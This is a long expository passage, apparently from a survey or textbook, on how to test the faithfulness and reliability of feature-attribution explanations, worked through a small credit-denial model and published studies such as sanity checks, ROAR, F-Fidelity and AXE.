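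Some models have a structure that makes the exact calculation quick. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists linear models, decision trees and a few others. For decision trees whose outputs are added into a score, the TreeSHAP algorithm needs time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. However, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the calculation is intractable in general when the trees return a class instead of a number. A lender with such a model may therefore get exact Shapley values quickly for the score but have no efficient way to get them for the denial. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes another shortcut, which replaces the exponential number of sets with a small number of structured evaluations. Its values are exact only for a surrogate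 of the model, so the tester has to check the surrogate too.

### How many cases a failure rate requires

The lender's claim tolerates one failed letter in 100. If letters fail at a rate p, the chance that n randomly chosen letters include no failure is (1 − p)^n. To support a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the sample must be so large that a rate of 1% would produce no failures at most 5% of the time:

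0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

This gives 299 letters without a failure, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The previous section used rounded versions of these numbers. They hardly depend on how many letters the lender sends in total, as long as it sends many more than it samples.

A good system can easily fail this test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, the chance of finding no failures among 299 letters is only 22%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. A lender that wants to allow for one failure has to plan a sample of 473 letters from the start, because adding letters after finding a failure would invalidate the calculation. If the claim has to hold separately for each of five regions, the lender needs five samples, or at least 1,495 letters.

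The number of model evaluations needed for each case is multiplied by the sample size. Checking 299 letters against exact Shapley values for 20 factors takes 299 × 1,048,576, or about 314 million, evaluations, while testing accuracy on the same sample takes 299. At the speed that Boetius and colleagues measured, the 314 million evaluations would take about 45 minutes, and checking the 2,995 letters for the stricter limit would take seven and a half hours. If all 20 factors are yes/no and the reference applicant stays the same, the lender can run the model once on each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and look up the results for every letter. The number of evaluations is therefore a poor measure of the effort for a table of this size, but it becomes a real obstacle with a few dozen features or a model that takes seconds to run.

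### Tests with people

A computer cannot tell whether an applicant understands her letter. Dembinsky and colleagues review only automated measures, but they regard tests with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help anyone. They say one advantage of automation is that it saves time and money.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes how much preparation even a simple survey took. Zofia Frackowiak, a master's student, wanted to compare three methods that highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relies on. She first needed pictures that a broad group of people could judge, and a pilot study led her to ten familiar animals, such as the elephant, the zebra and the panda. The pilot also showed that the methods' different graphics confused participants, so she converted the graphics to one format.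 The final survey included questions about the participants' background and about which parts of each animal matter for recognising it.

She collected 148 completed surveys. For each picture, participants chose up to two explanations as the best. A method called ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, and the others received 763 and 643. All this work measured plausibility, meaning which explanations people preferred. To find out whether the explanations helped people predict or correct the classifier, she would have needed a different study with tasks that have right and wrong answers.

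Researchers often do not test explanations with users. According to a review that Stefanowski cites, 97% of the papers examined pointed out that explanations serve users, but most of them did not evaluate the explanations in a user study.

### Results that expire

Stefanowski points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data, while in practice both change. Explanations can then become outdated, inconsistent over time and misleading. Test results also become outdated, sometimes after a change that looks trivial.

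Suppose the lender becomes more cautious and lowers its threshold for denial from 2 to 0.5. The score formula, the Shapley values for the score, and the letters all stay the same. Our applicant's letter used to pass the lender's test, but it now fails because her score without high debt and missed payments would be 1, which is now enough for a denial. The letters that failed before went to applicants with a short history and either high debt or missed payments. Those letters named both factors, and they now pass because either factor alone is enough for a denial. A test report from before the change would now be wrong about both groups.

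The result can also become outdated without any change to the model, because the failure rate depends on how common the problematic applicants are. If the lender advertises to younger people and this raises the share of problematic applicants among the denials from 0.5% to 2%, the original claim is no longer true. The result of a user study may likewise no longer hold for new recipients, for instance when the lender starts sending its letters in a second language.

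The lender also has to repeat accuracy tests when it changes the model, but it can reuse the same labelled cases because whether a borrower repaid doesn't depend on the model. The correct reasons for a decision do, so the lender has to establish them again for each new model. A lender that retrains every month and checks 299 letters each time checks 3,588 a year. If software does the checking, this takes little effort after the first time. Repeating a study with 148 participants every month would take far more.

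### When the effort is modest

Published figures for the effort are mostly running times and numbers of participants. Nobody seems to have published the working hours or total cost of a complete test of a system's explanations, so it is hard to say whether the effort is exceptionally high compared with other software tests. The query bounds are the strongest evidence that it can be, and these bounds apply to outsiders testing complex models with many features.

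An inside tester with a simple model has few of these problems. Günther and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both SHAP and LIME recover the coefficients of a linear model. If the lender uses a linear model, the tester can therefore use its coefficients, which anyone can read, as an oracle for the explanation software. For the credit model, she can check every possible letter, as in the previous section, so she doesn't need a sample. She needs only the lender's records to see how often each input occurs.

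A narrow claim takes less work to test, even when the model is large and unreadable. The tester needs only three runs of the model to check the lender's claim for a letter with two factors. A sample of 299 such letters takes 897 runs, whether the model has four factors or 400. She needs access to the model, but not Shapley values or a region around the applicant. She can tell from the claim what the model should do in each run, so the claim serves as the oracle.

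## Control tests: random models, repeated runs and manipulated explanations

A control test checks an explanation method in a situation set up so that the tester knows what should happen, even if she doesn't know the correct explanation for a case. For example, if she replaces the model with a different one, the explanations should change. Control tests need little computation and no participants, so it makes sense to run them before more demanding tests. A failure points to a fault in the explanation method, or sometimes in the test itself, but a method can pass and still give wrong explanations.

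### Explaining a model with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known control tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a study of heat maps for image classifiers. They computed a heat map with the trained network, replaced the network's fitted numbers with random ones, computed the map again and measured how similar the two maps were. In one version, they randomised the network layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps after each step. If a map stays the same throughout, it can't show what the network has learned, because the random network has learned nothing.

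In a second test, another network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its heat maps should differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels. This test requires a complete training run, while the test with random weights requires no training.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a model. People who see the outline of a bird in such a map may believe that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

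Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several layers had become random, and ranking the pixels by absolute value still gave a similar order. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The credit model shows what each outcome can mean. Suppose the tester replaces the lender's formula with an arbitrary one, s = 3F + H, which also denies our applicant. The Shapley values are now 3 for frequent moves, 1 for short history and 0 for the other two factors. She tries three programs that write letters with two reasons:

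| Program names | Letter for the real model | Letter for the arbitrary model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first two factors present, in the fixed order D, M, H, F | D and M | D and M | fails |
| the two factors with the largest Shapley values | D and M | F and H | passes |
| the two factors with the smallest Shapley values | H and F | D and M | passes |

The program with the fixed order writes the right letter for our applicant only by chance, because it would write the same letter for any model. The program with the smallest values passes the test even though its letter for the real model is wrong.

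### Why the outcome depends on the task and the measure

A correct heat map can also stay the same when the network is randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit too, so a correct map could highlight it for both the trained and the random network.

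Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those for the random network. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, a kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues warn against, but it is more reliable here because the design of the task determines which object matters. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that results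 for images do not transfer directly to text.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. A common measure for images, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two maps A and B patch by patch and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A program that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this test.

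Randomising only the top layers also changes the network less than one might expect, because strong signals from the intact lower layers tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues calculate that, after passing through random weights, a group of weak signals has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than an equally large group of strong ones, if every strong signal is at least ten times as large as every weak one. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too, but the test gives a better score to a less faithful method whose explanations change more than the model does.

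They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an explanation, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Even this yes/no result depends on how one measures the change. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier with a built-in explanation map and reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after full randomisation. That suggests a clear failure, but the most important tenths of the image in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high whenever the numbers compared are all positive and roughly equal. The attributions (4, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 4), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.95 although their order is reversed. For letters that name two factors, it would make more sense to compare the factors named before and after randomisation, since applicants see nothing else.

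A tester also needs a rule for scoring blank (constant) maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation, deliberately leaves out SSIM, and counts a blank map as completely different from the original. LIME and a version of SHAP returned such maps for a random network whose output no longer depended on the image. Counting them as different seems right, because a blank map is the correct explanation of a model that ignores its input.

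### The revised randomisation tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One of them, the smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT), averages the explanations over about 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

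Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole model is random:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here e is the explanation of the trained model and ê is the explanation of the random one, so each case needs only two explanations. The function ξ measures complexity as the entropy of the binned attribution values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. Hedström and colleagues expect the explanation of a random model to carry less information and therefore to have higher entropy, so q should be positive.

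The new test changed the ranking of methods considerably and moved Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient. Randomly generated attributions ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but they did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three tests in 16 settings. The original test never scored highest, but no test scored above 0.74 out of 1. The explanations from every method they examined changed to some degree when the model became random, so all the methods pass the yes/no version.

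Efficient MPRT has the weakness that its score depends only on the spread of the values, not on which factors they belong to. Suppose the tester does not fully randomise the credit model but only swaps the roles of the factors, so that the formula becomes 3 · max(H, F) + D. Our applicant's Shapley values are still 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, but they now belong to different factors. The entropy is the same and q is 0, although every reason in the letter has changed.

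The established methods all pass the yes/no test, so a lender that uses one learns little from another pass. The test is more useful for the lender's own software, which might be writing letters from a fixed template or still be explaining last year's model. Such faults are easy to overlook because the letters look normal. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a procedure for interpreting a model's neurons, uses control tests in a similar way. Two of its nine checks compare the results with what arithmetic or sampling alone would produce, and nobody should interpret the results if either fails. The other seven only describe the limits within which the results can be used.

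### Repeated runs and small changes

Many explanation methods use random numbers, so the tester should rerun them on the same case with a new random seed, the starting value for those numbers. *SAM* (2020) examines a method that searches for the part of an image that lowers the model's score most when blurred. Its heat maps varied with the seed, the number of search steps and the strength of the blur, none of which is part of the model.

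Suppose the lender estimates our applicant's Shapley values from ten randomly chosen orders of her four factors. The estimate for high debt is then 3 times the share of orders in which it comes before missed payments, while short history always gets exactly 1. If high debt comes first in only three of the ten orders, its estimate is 0.9 and short history takes its place in the letter. The same can happen to missed payments. The chance that one of the two drops out is

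2 · (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 ≈ 34%

About a third of the runs would therefore produce a letter that names short history and fails the lender's test. With 100 orders, the chance falls below 0.1%. If the lender used the same seed every time, the letter would never change, but the estimate would be no more accurate. So the tester has to choose new seeds herself.

A tester can also make small changes to the input that leave the output unchanged. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers shifted all the input values by a constant. The network's prediction stayed the same, but several kinds of heat map changed. The paper also cites Rudin for the opposite fault, in which two very different predictions received almost the same heat map.

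However, the correct explanation can change even when the output doesn't. If our applicant clears her missed payments, her score is still 4, but her correct Shapley values change from 1.5 for each of the two factors to 3 for high debt and 0 for missed payments. A tester who required stability here would reject a correct method. The tester could safely require stability if our applicant instead stopped moving house, because the model ignores that factor. With an unreadable model, testers often don't know which factors are ignored, so an unstable explanation is a reason to investigate but doesn't settle whether the method is at fault.

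### When explanation methods disagree

Another cheap check is to explain the same case with several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American companies, and 22 of them said that they almost always do this. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all considered the attribution numbers of different methods incomparable, so they looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

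| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| feature agreement | share of the top k features that both explanations name |
| rank agreement | share that both name in the same position |
| sign agreement | share that both name with the same sign |
| signed rank agreement | share that both name in the same position and with the same sign |
| rank correlation | the order of a chosen set of features |
| pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the chosen set that both put in the same order |

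Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on predictions about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods rated whole patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches, while integrated gradients and another gradient method had a rank correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

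These numbers are hard to compare between datasets. The defendant dataset had seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Rank agreement between two random rankings of n features averages 1/n, which is 0.14 for the defendants but only about 0.02 for a 44-word news text. Part of the apparent increase in disagreement for longer inputs therefore comes from the larger number of features. Some of the results are still striking, since a negative correlation is worse than chance.

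In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but this figure does not show how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement.

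### What agreement between methods can prove

Schuster and Boge propose to make agreement a requirement. For a case z, the explanations X(z) and X̂(z) from two methods should satisfy

d( X(z), φ(X̂(z)) ) < ε

where φ converts one explanation into the format of the other, d is a measure of distance and ε is a tolerance that depends on the setting. Agreement counts only if the methods also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since two methods that always return the same picture would agree every time.

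Before comparing methods, one has to check each separately. A method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently, though different cases occasionally deserve the same explanation. The idea comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several instruments with different sources of error produce it. Schuster and Boge, whose study is conceptual and contains no experiments, acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, but they consider explanations that fail these requirements unreliable.

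Agreement and stability don't show that a model uses a factor. In the credit model from the first section, two programs that fill in missing factors with likely values may both give frequent moves a positive number, and each may be perfectly stable, even though the model doesn't use that factor.

Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. For our applicant, removing each factor alone ranks short history first, while Shapley values rank high debt and missed payments joint first. The feature agreement for the top factor is therefore 0.

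Schuster and Boge ask for agreement only between methods with the same goal, and they could reply that the two methods have different goals. But both methods explain an individual score, so "the same goal" would have to mean the same precisely defined quantity. Methods that estimate the same quantity often share assumptions, for example about how to fill in missing features, and so can share errors. Agreement is strong evidence only when the methods estimate the same quantity using different assumptions, and such pairs may be hard to find.

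A developer can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. This may be harmless if the model becomes simpler and the explanations become more accurate. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct when the model was trained to produce it.

### When the provider has a reason to mislead

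The tests so far assume that errors are accidental. But a lender that illegally uses a protected attribute such as race or sex has a reason to keep it out of its explanations. According to Krishna and colleagues, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated in this way. Both methods run the model on artificially altered inputs, and a dishonest lender can make the model behave differently on these than on real loan applications. The explanation then leaves out an attribute that affects real decisions. Running the method again with new seeds wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would comparing LIME with SHAP, because both can be manipulated in the same way.

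An auditor who receives only decisions and letters may need an impractical number of cases to detect manipulated explanations, as the query bounds in the previous section show. If she can run the model herself, she can take real applications, change only the protected attribute and see whether any decision changes. Any change shows that the model uses the attribute, even if no letter mentions it. If no decision changes, the model may still rely on something closely related, such as a postcode. She also has to make sure that the lender uses the same model for its customers.

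The lender could also mislead without manipulating the model, by choosing convenient settings for the explanation method. With ten random orders per letter, missed payments drop out of our applicant's letter in about 17% of runs, so a lender trying to omit them would need about six attempts on average. To prevent this, the lender and the auditor can fix the settings before anyone sees the results. These settings have to include the reference applicant, the number of samples and the treatment of missing features. Someone other than the lender should choose the random seed, once the lender can no longer change the model.

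A company that refuses to disclose its model can use cryptography to prove that it followed such an agreement. In *ExpProof* (2025), the company first publishes a commitment, a digital record of the model that the company cannot later change without detection. With each explanation, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify a calculation without seeing the confidential numbers. *ExpProof* adapts LIME to make such proofs practical and demonstrates them for neural networks and random forests (models that combine many decision trees).

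The proof guarantees that the company used the committed model and calculated the explanation correctly by the declared method. It doesn't guarantee that LIME is a faithful method, that the declared settings suit the purpose, or that the applicant's data are accurate. A company can commit to a model that behaves differently on LIME's altered inputs, calculate a misleading explanation exactly as declared, and still supply a valid proof.

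## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Control tests would detect a program that writes letters without using the model, but not one that uses the model and then names the two least important factors. A perturbation test can detect both. The tester changes the factors presented as important in an explanation and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

### Removing features in order

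In the most common version, the tester ranks the features by their attributions and replaces the top one with a reference value. She runs the model, replaces the next feature as well, and continues until none is left. She then repeats the test with the features in random orders. If the top-ranked features are the important ones, the model's score should fall sooner in the ranked order than in the random ones.

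For our applicant, who starts with a score of 4, the results are:

| Order of removal | Score after each removal | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| D, M, H, F (largest Shapley value first) | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2.75 |
| H, D, M, F | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| F, H, D, M (smallest Shapley value first) | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1.5 |
| average of all 24 orders | 3.75, 3, 1.75, 0 | 1.875 |

The Shapley order gives the largest drop possible, and the reversed order does worse than chance. However, the order M, D, H, F also reaches 2.75, so a random order would get the best result one time in twelve. The tester therefore needs many applicants before she can learn much from the comparison with random orders.

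The scores in each row form a deletion curve. An insertion curve runs the other way, starting from the reference applicant and adding our applicant's features in order of importance:

deletion(k) = s(x without its top k features)

insertion(k) = s(reference with the top k features of x)

Researchers usually reduce each curve to its average or to the area under it. A faithful explanation should have a low deletion curve and a high insertion curve, but there may be no order that is best on both. The order D, M, H, F has insertion scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.5. The order D, H, M, F does better on insertion, averaging 3.75, but worse on deletion, where the average drop is 2.25. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in the same way for letters with two reasons.

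The curves use only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the size of the numbers, by checking whether the attributions of the removed features add up to the change in the score:

infidelity = average over R of [ Σ φᵢ − (s(x) − s(x without R)) ]²

R is a set of removed features, the sum runs over the features in R, and a lower infidelity is better. If the tester uses all sixteen sets equally often, our applicant's Shapley values have an infidelity of 1.125. The error comes from the sets that contain high debt or missed payments but not both. For these sets, the Shapley values predict a drop of 1.5 that doesn't happen.

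Some other attributions have lower infidelity. The attribution 1.2, 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 has the lowest possible value, 0.675, but it gives frequent moves a negative number even though the model ignores them. If the tester removes only one factor at a time, the best attribution gives 0 to every factor except short history and has an infidelity of 0.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) show that for any measure that compares an explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on altered inputs, one can define an explanation method that minimises it. LIME, SHAP and the gradient each minimise such a measure for some choice of altered inputs. A method may therefore do well in such a test because it makes the same assumptions as the test.

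### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing a feature can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a lender's model uses monthly income and monthly loan repayments, and the tester removes income by setting it to zero. The altered applicant repays £900 a month with no income. The training data included no such applicant, so the model's score may be arbitrary. If the score drops sharply, the tester can't tell whether income was important or the input was strange. The small credit model avoids this problem because its formula is meant to cover all sixteen inputs.

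The effect can be very large for images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore happened because the first network had not been trained on such pictures, not because the pictures had lost information.

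The choice of replacement value is part of this problem, and it can change the result even when every altered input is familiar. Suppose the tester replaces each removed factor with its most common value among all applicants, and most applicants have high debt but none of the other factors. Removing high debt then means replacing it with high debt, which leaves the input unchanged.

| Order of removal | Average drop, all factors replaced by 0 | Average drop, factors replaced by the most common value |
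|---|---|---|
| D, M, H, F | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| H, D, M, F | 2.5 | 1 |
| average of all 24 orders | 1.875 | 0.625 |

The best order under the first choice does worse than chance under the second. The second choice works poorly for denial letters because the lender would also deny an applicant with only high debt, who scores 3. A tester whose software uses the most common values by default might not notice this.

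### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The more the accuracy falls, the better the explanation method. The fall is not due to the pictures' unusual appearance, because the new network was trained on pictures altered in the same way.

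By this measure, many popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than a random choice of pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of a heat map, clearly beat a random choice.

ROAR takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants at five removal levels on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs per dataset for eight methods and left out ImageNet for that reason.

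A more basic objection is that retraining produces a different model. If high debt and missed payments almost always occur together in the lender's records, a model retrained without the debt column can rely on missed payments and lose hardly any accuracy. ROAR would then rate high debt as unimportant, even if the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both this objection and the problem of redundant features. They recommend testing with different fractions of the features removed, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone.

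Their own demonstration shows that the two questions can have different answers. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone, which Hooker and colleagues count as the correct result. But the twelve features share a source of noise with the informative four, so a linear model can use them to cancel that noise. The original model may well have relied on them. If it did, the test without retraining correctly identified features the model used, even though ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could predict the label equally well without them.

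ROAR can also give better scores to maps that contain less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct an example with two coin tosses as features and the first toss as the label. One explanation marks the first toss as important in half the cases and the second in the other half, depending on the model being explained. Another always marks the first toss, regardless of the model. ROAR gives this one the better score because removing the first toss always removes the information needed to predict the label.

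With real pictures, the shape of the removed area makes a large difference. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs, without using a model to choose which pixels to remove. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% when they removed one solid rectangle. They then blurred the heat maps of several explanation methods. Although blurring cannot add information about the model, it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, in some cases only slightly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps raised it to the level of two competitors with smoother maps. A lender that chose its explanation method by ROAR score alone might therefore pick the one with the blurriest heat maps.

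### Better replacement values and fine-tuning

Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the pattern of blanked pixels can reveal the label. If the blanked area is shaped like a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise its outline. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to see by filling them with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. ROAD needs no retraining, which saves most of the computation, but it still tends to give blurry maps better scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

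Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the original model as a starting point and make a copy used to damaged inputs. They fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further, on inputs from which they have removed random features, up to a fraction β of the total. Since the removals don't depend on any explanation, they can't leak what an explanation method has found, and one copy serves for all methods. In the test itself, the tester removes a random part of the features that an explanation ranks highest, but never more than β of the whole input. For example, with 1,000 pixels, β = 10% and an explanation of 300 pixels, she removes at most 100 of the 300. The result is

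FFid⁺ = average over cases of [ 1(copy is right on x) − P(copy is right after the removal) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A second version, FFid⁻, removes low-ranked features instead, and there a small change is better.

To check whether the test ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues took heat maps from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. More noise should mean a worse explanation, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered this order for GradCAM maps when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. A value of −1 means the correct order and +1 the exact reverse.

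| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, ROAR and plain removal ranked the noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity did best, though far from perfectly. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, all three tests recovered the correct order on both datasets. For text, plain removal came close to the perfect result, and fine-tuning had no clear benefit. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first removing random features and measuring the model's accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, plain removal is preferable because it is simpler.

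Their experiment shows that a test can detect added noise, but not that it would correctly rank two different explanation methods when neither is just a noisier version of the other. The result also describes the fine-tuned copy of the model, which may have learned to rely on other features. This is a problem for a lender, whose letters have to be right about the model that made the decision.

### Predicting the output from the named features

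AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation", tests explanations without altering inputs. Rawal and colleagues start from the idea that the important features should be those that predict the model's output. For each case, the tester takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the k real cases most similar on those features alone, and takes a vote among the model's outputs for these neighbours. The explanation's score is the share of cases in which the vote matches the model's output for the case itself.

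Rawal and colleagues tested AXE against deliberate concealment, using Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP. The manipulated models used only a protected attribute on real cases (sex for loans, race in two criminal justice datasets), but switched to one or two harmless features, called foils, on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues then built competing explanations by hand. A good measure should score the explanations that named the protected attribute as the most important feature higher than those that named a foil.

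AXE rated the honest explanations above the foils in all ten settings, scoring the former 0.955 to 1 and the latter 0.68 to 0.765. Two measures based on altered inputs did worse. The prediction gap on important features, which measures how much the output changes when the named features change, was wrong in three settings. The corresponding measure for unimportant features was wrong in seven. Both measures use artificial inputs, so the attack can mislead them too.

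This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, but the setting favors AXE. The protected attribute completely determined the decisions, so it predicted them almost perfectly. AXE measures how well features predict the model's output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it. If frequent moves went along with high debt in the lender's records, a letter naming frequent moves could score well on AXE even if the model didn't use them.

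Even a factor that the credit model ignores can pass the test. Suppose all sixteen inputs are equally common and the vote includes everyone with the same value of the named factor. The model denies six of the eight inputs with frequent moves and six of the eight without. If every denial letter gave frequent moves as the only reason, the vote would always predict denial and be right for all twelve denied inputs. A lender that tests only its denial letters would therefore get a perfect result. To detect the problem, it would have to compare the vote's accuracy with that of a prediction that uses no factors.

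AXE also cannot separate two models that give the same outputs on all real cases, even if one relies on debt and the other on missed payments. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, want evaluations to ignore what a model does on unrealistic inputs, because that is where manipulated models differ from unmanipulated ones. This makes sense for detecting concealment, but an applicant who is about to change one factor and not the other needs to know what the model does with combinations that are rare in the records.

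### What an attribution cannot tell

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some questions about a model can't be answered reliably from its attributions, even when these are calculated exactly. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the features don't interact, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

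A model with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose the reference applicant earns £20,000, our applicant earns £40,000, and a higher score now favours approval. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these incomes and continues to rise. In model B, it climbs from 0 to 1.5 at £35,000, then falls to 1 at £40,000 and continues to fall. A complete method must give income the value 1 in both models, because the score is 1 higher at £40,000 than at £20,000 in each. But earning slightly more would help the applicant in model A and hurt her in model B.

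The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include functions with any given behaviour near the applicant and straight-line pieces elsewhere, which holds for neural networks of moderate size. Someone who knows only the attribution then tries to decide between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity and specificity be her guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two descriptions, in the worst case over all the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

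specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The reason is the one in the example. One can always bend the model far from the applicant until the attribution has any desired value, without changing anything near her.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions and a worst case over all possible models may therefore be too pessimistic. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables and three with images. They then tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the correct answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and ran the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME, which examine how the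 model behaves near the input being explained, did much better on some of the table datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

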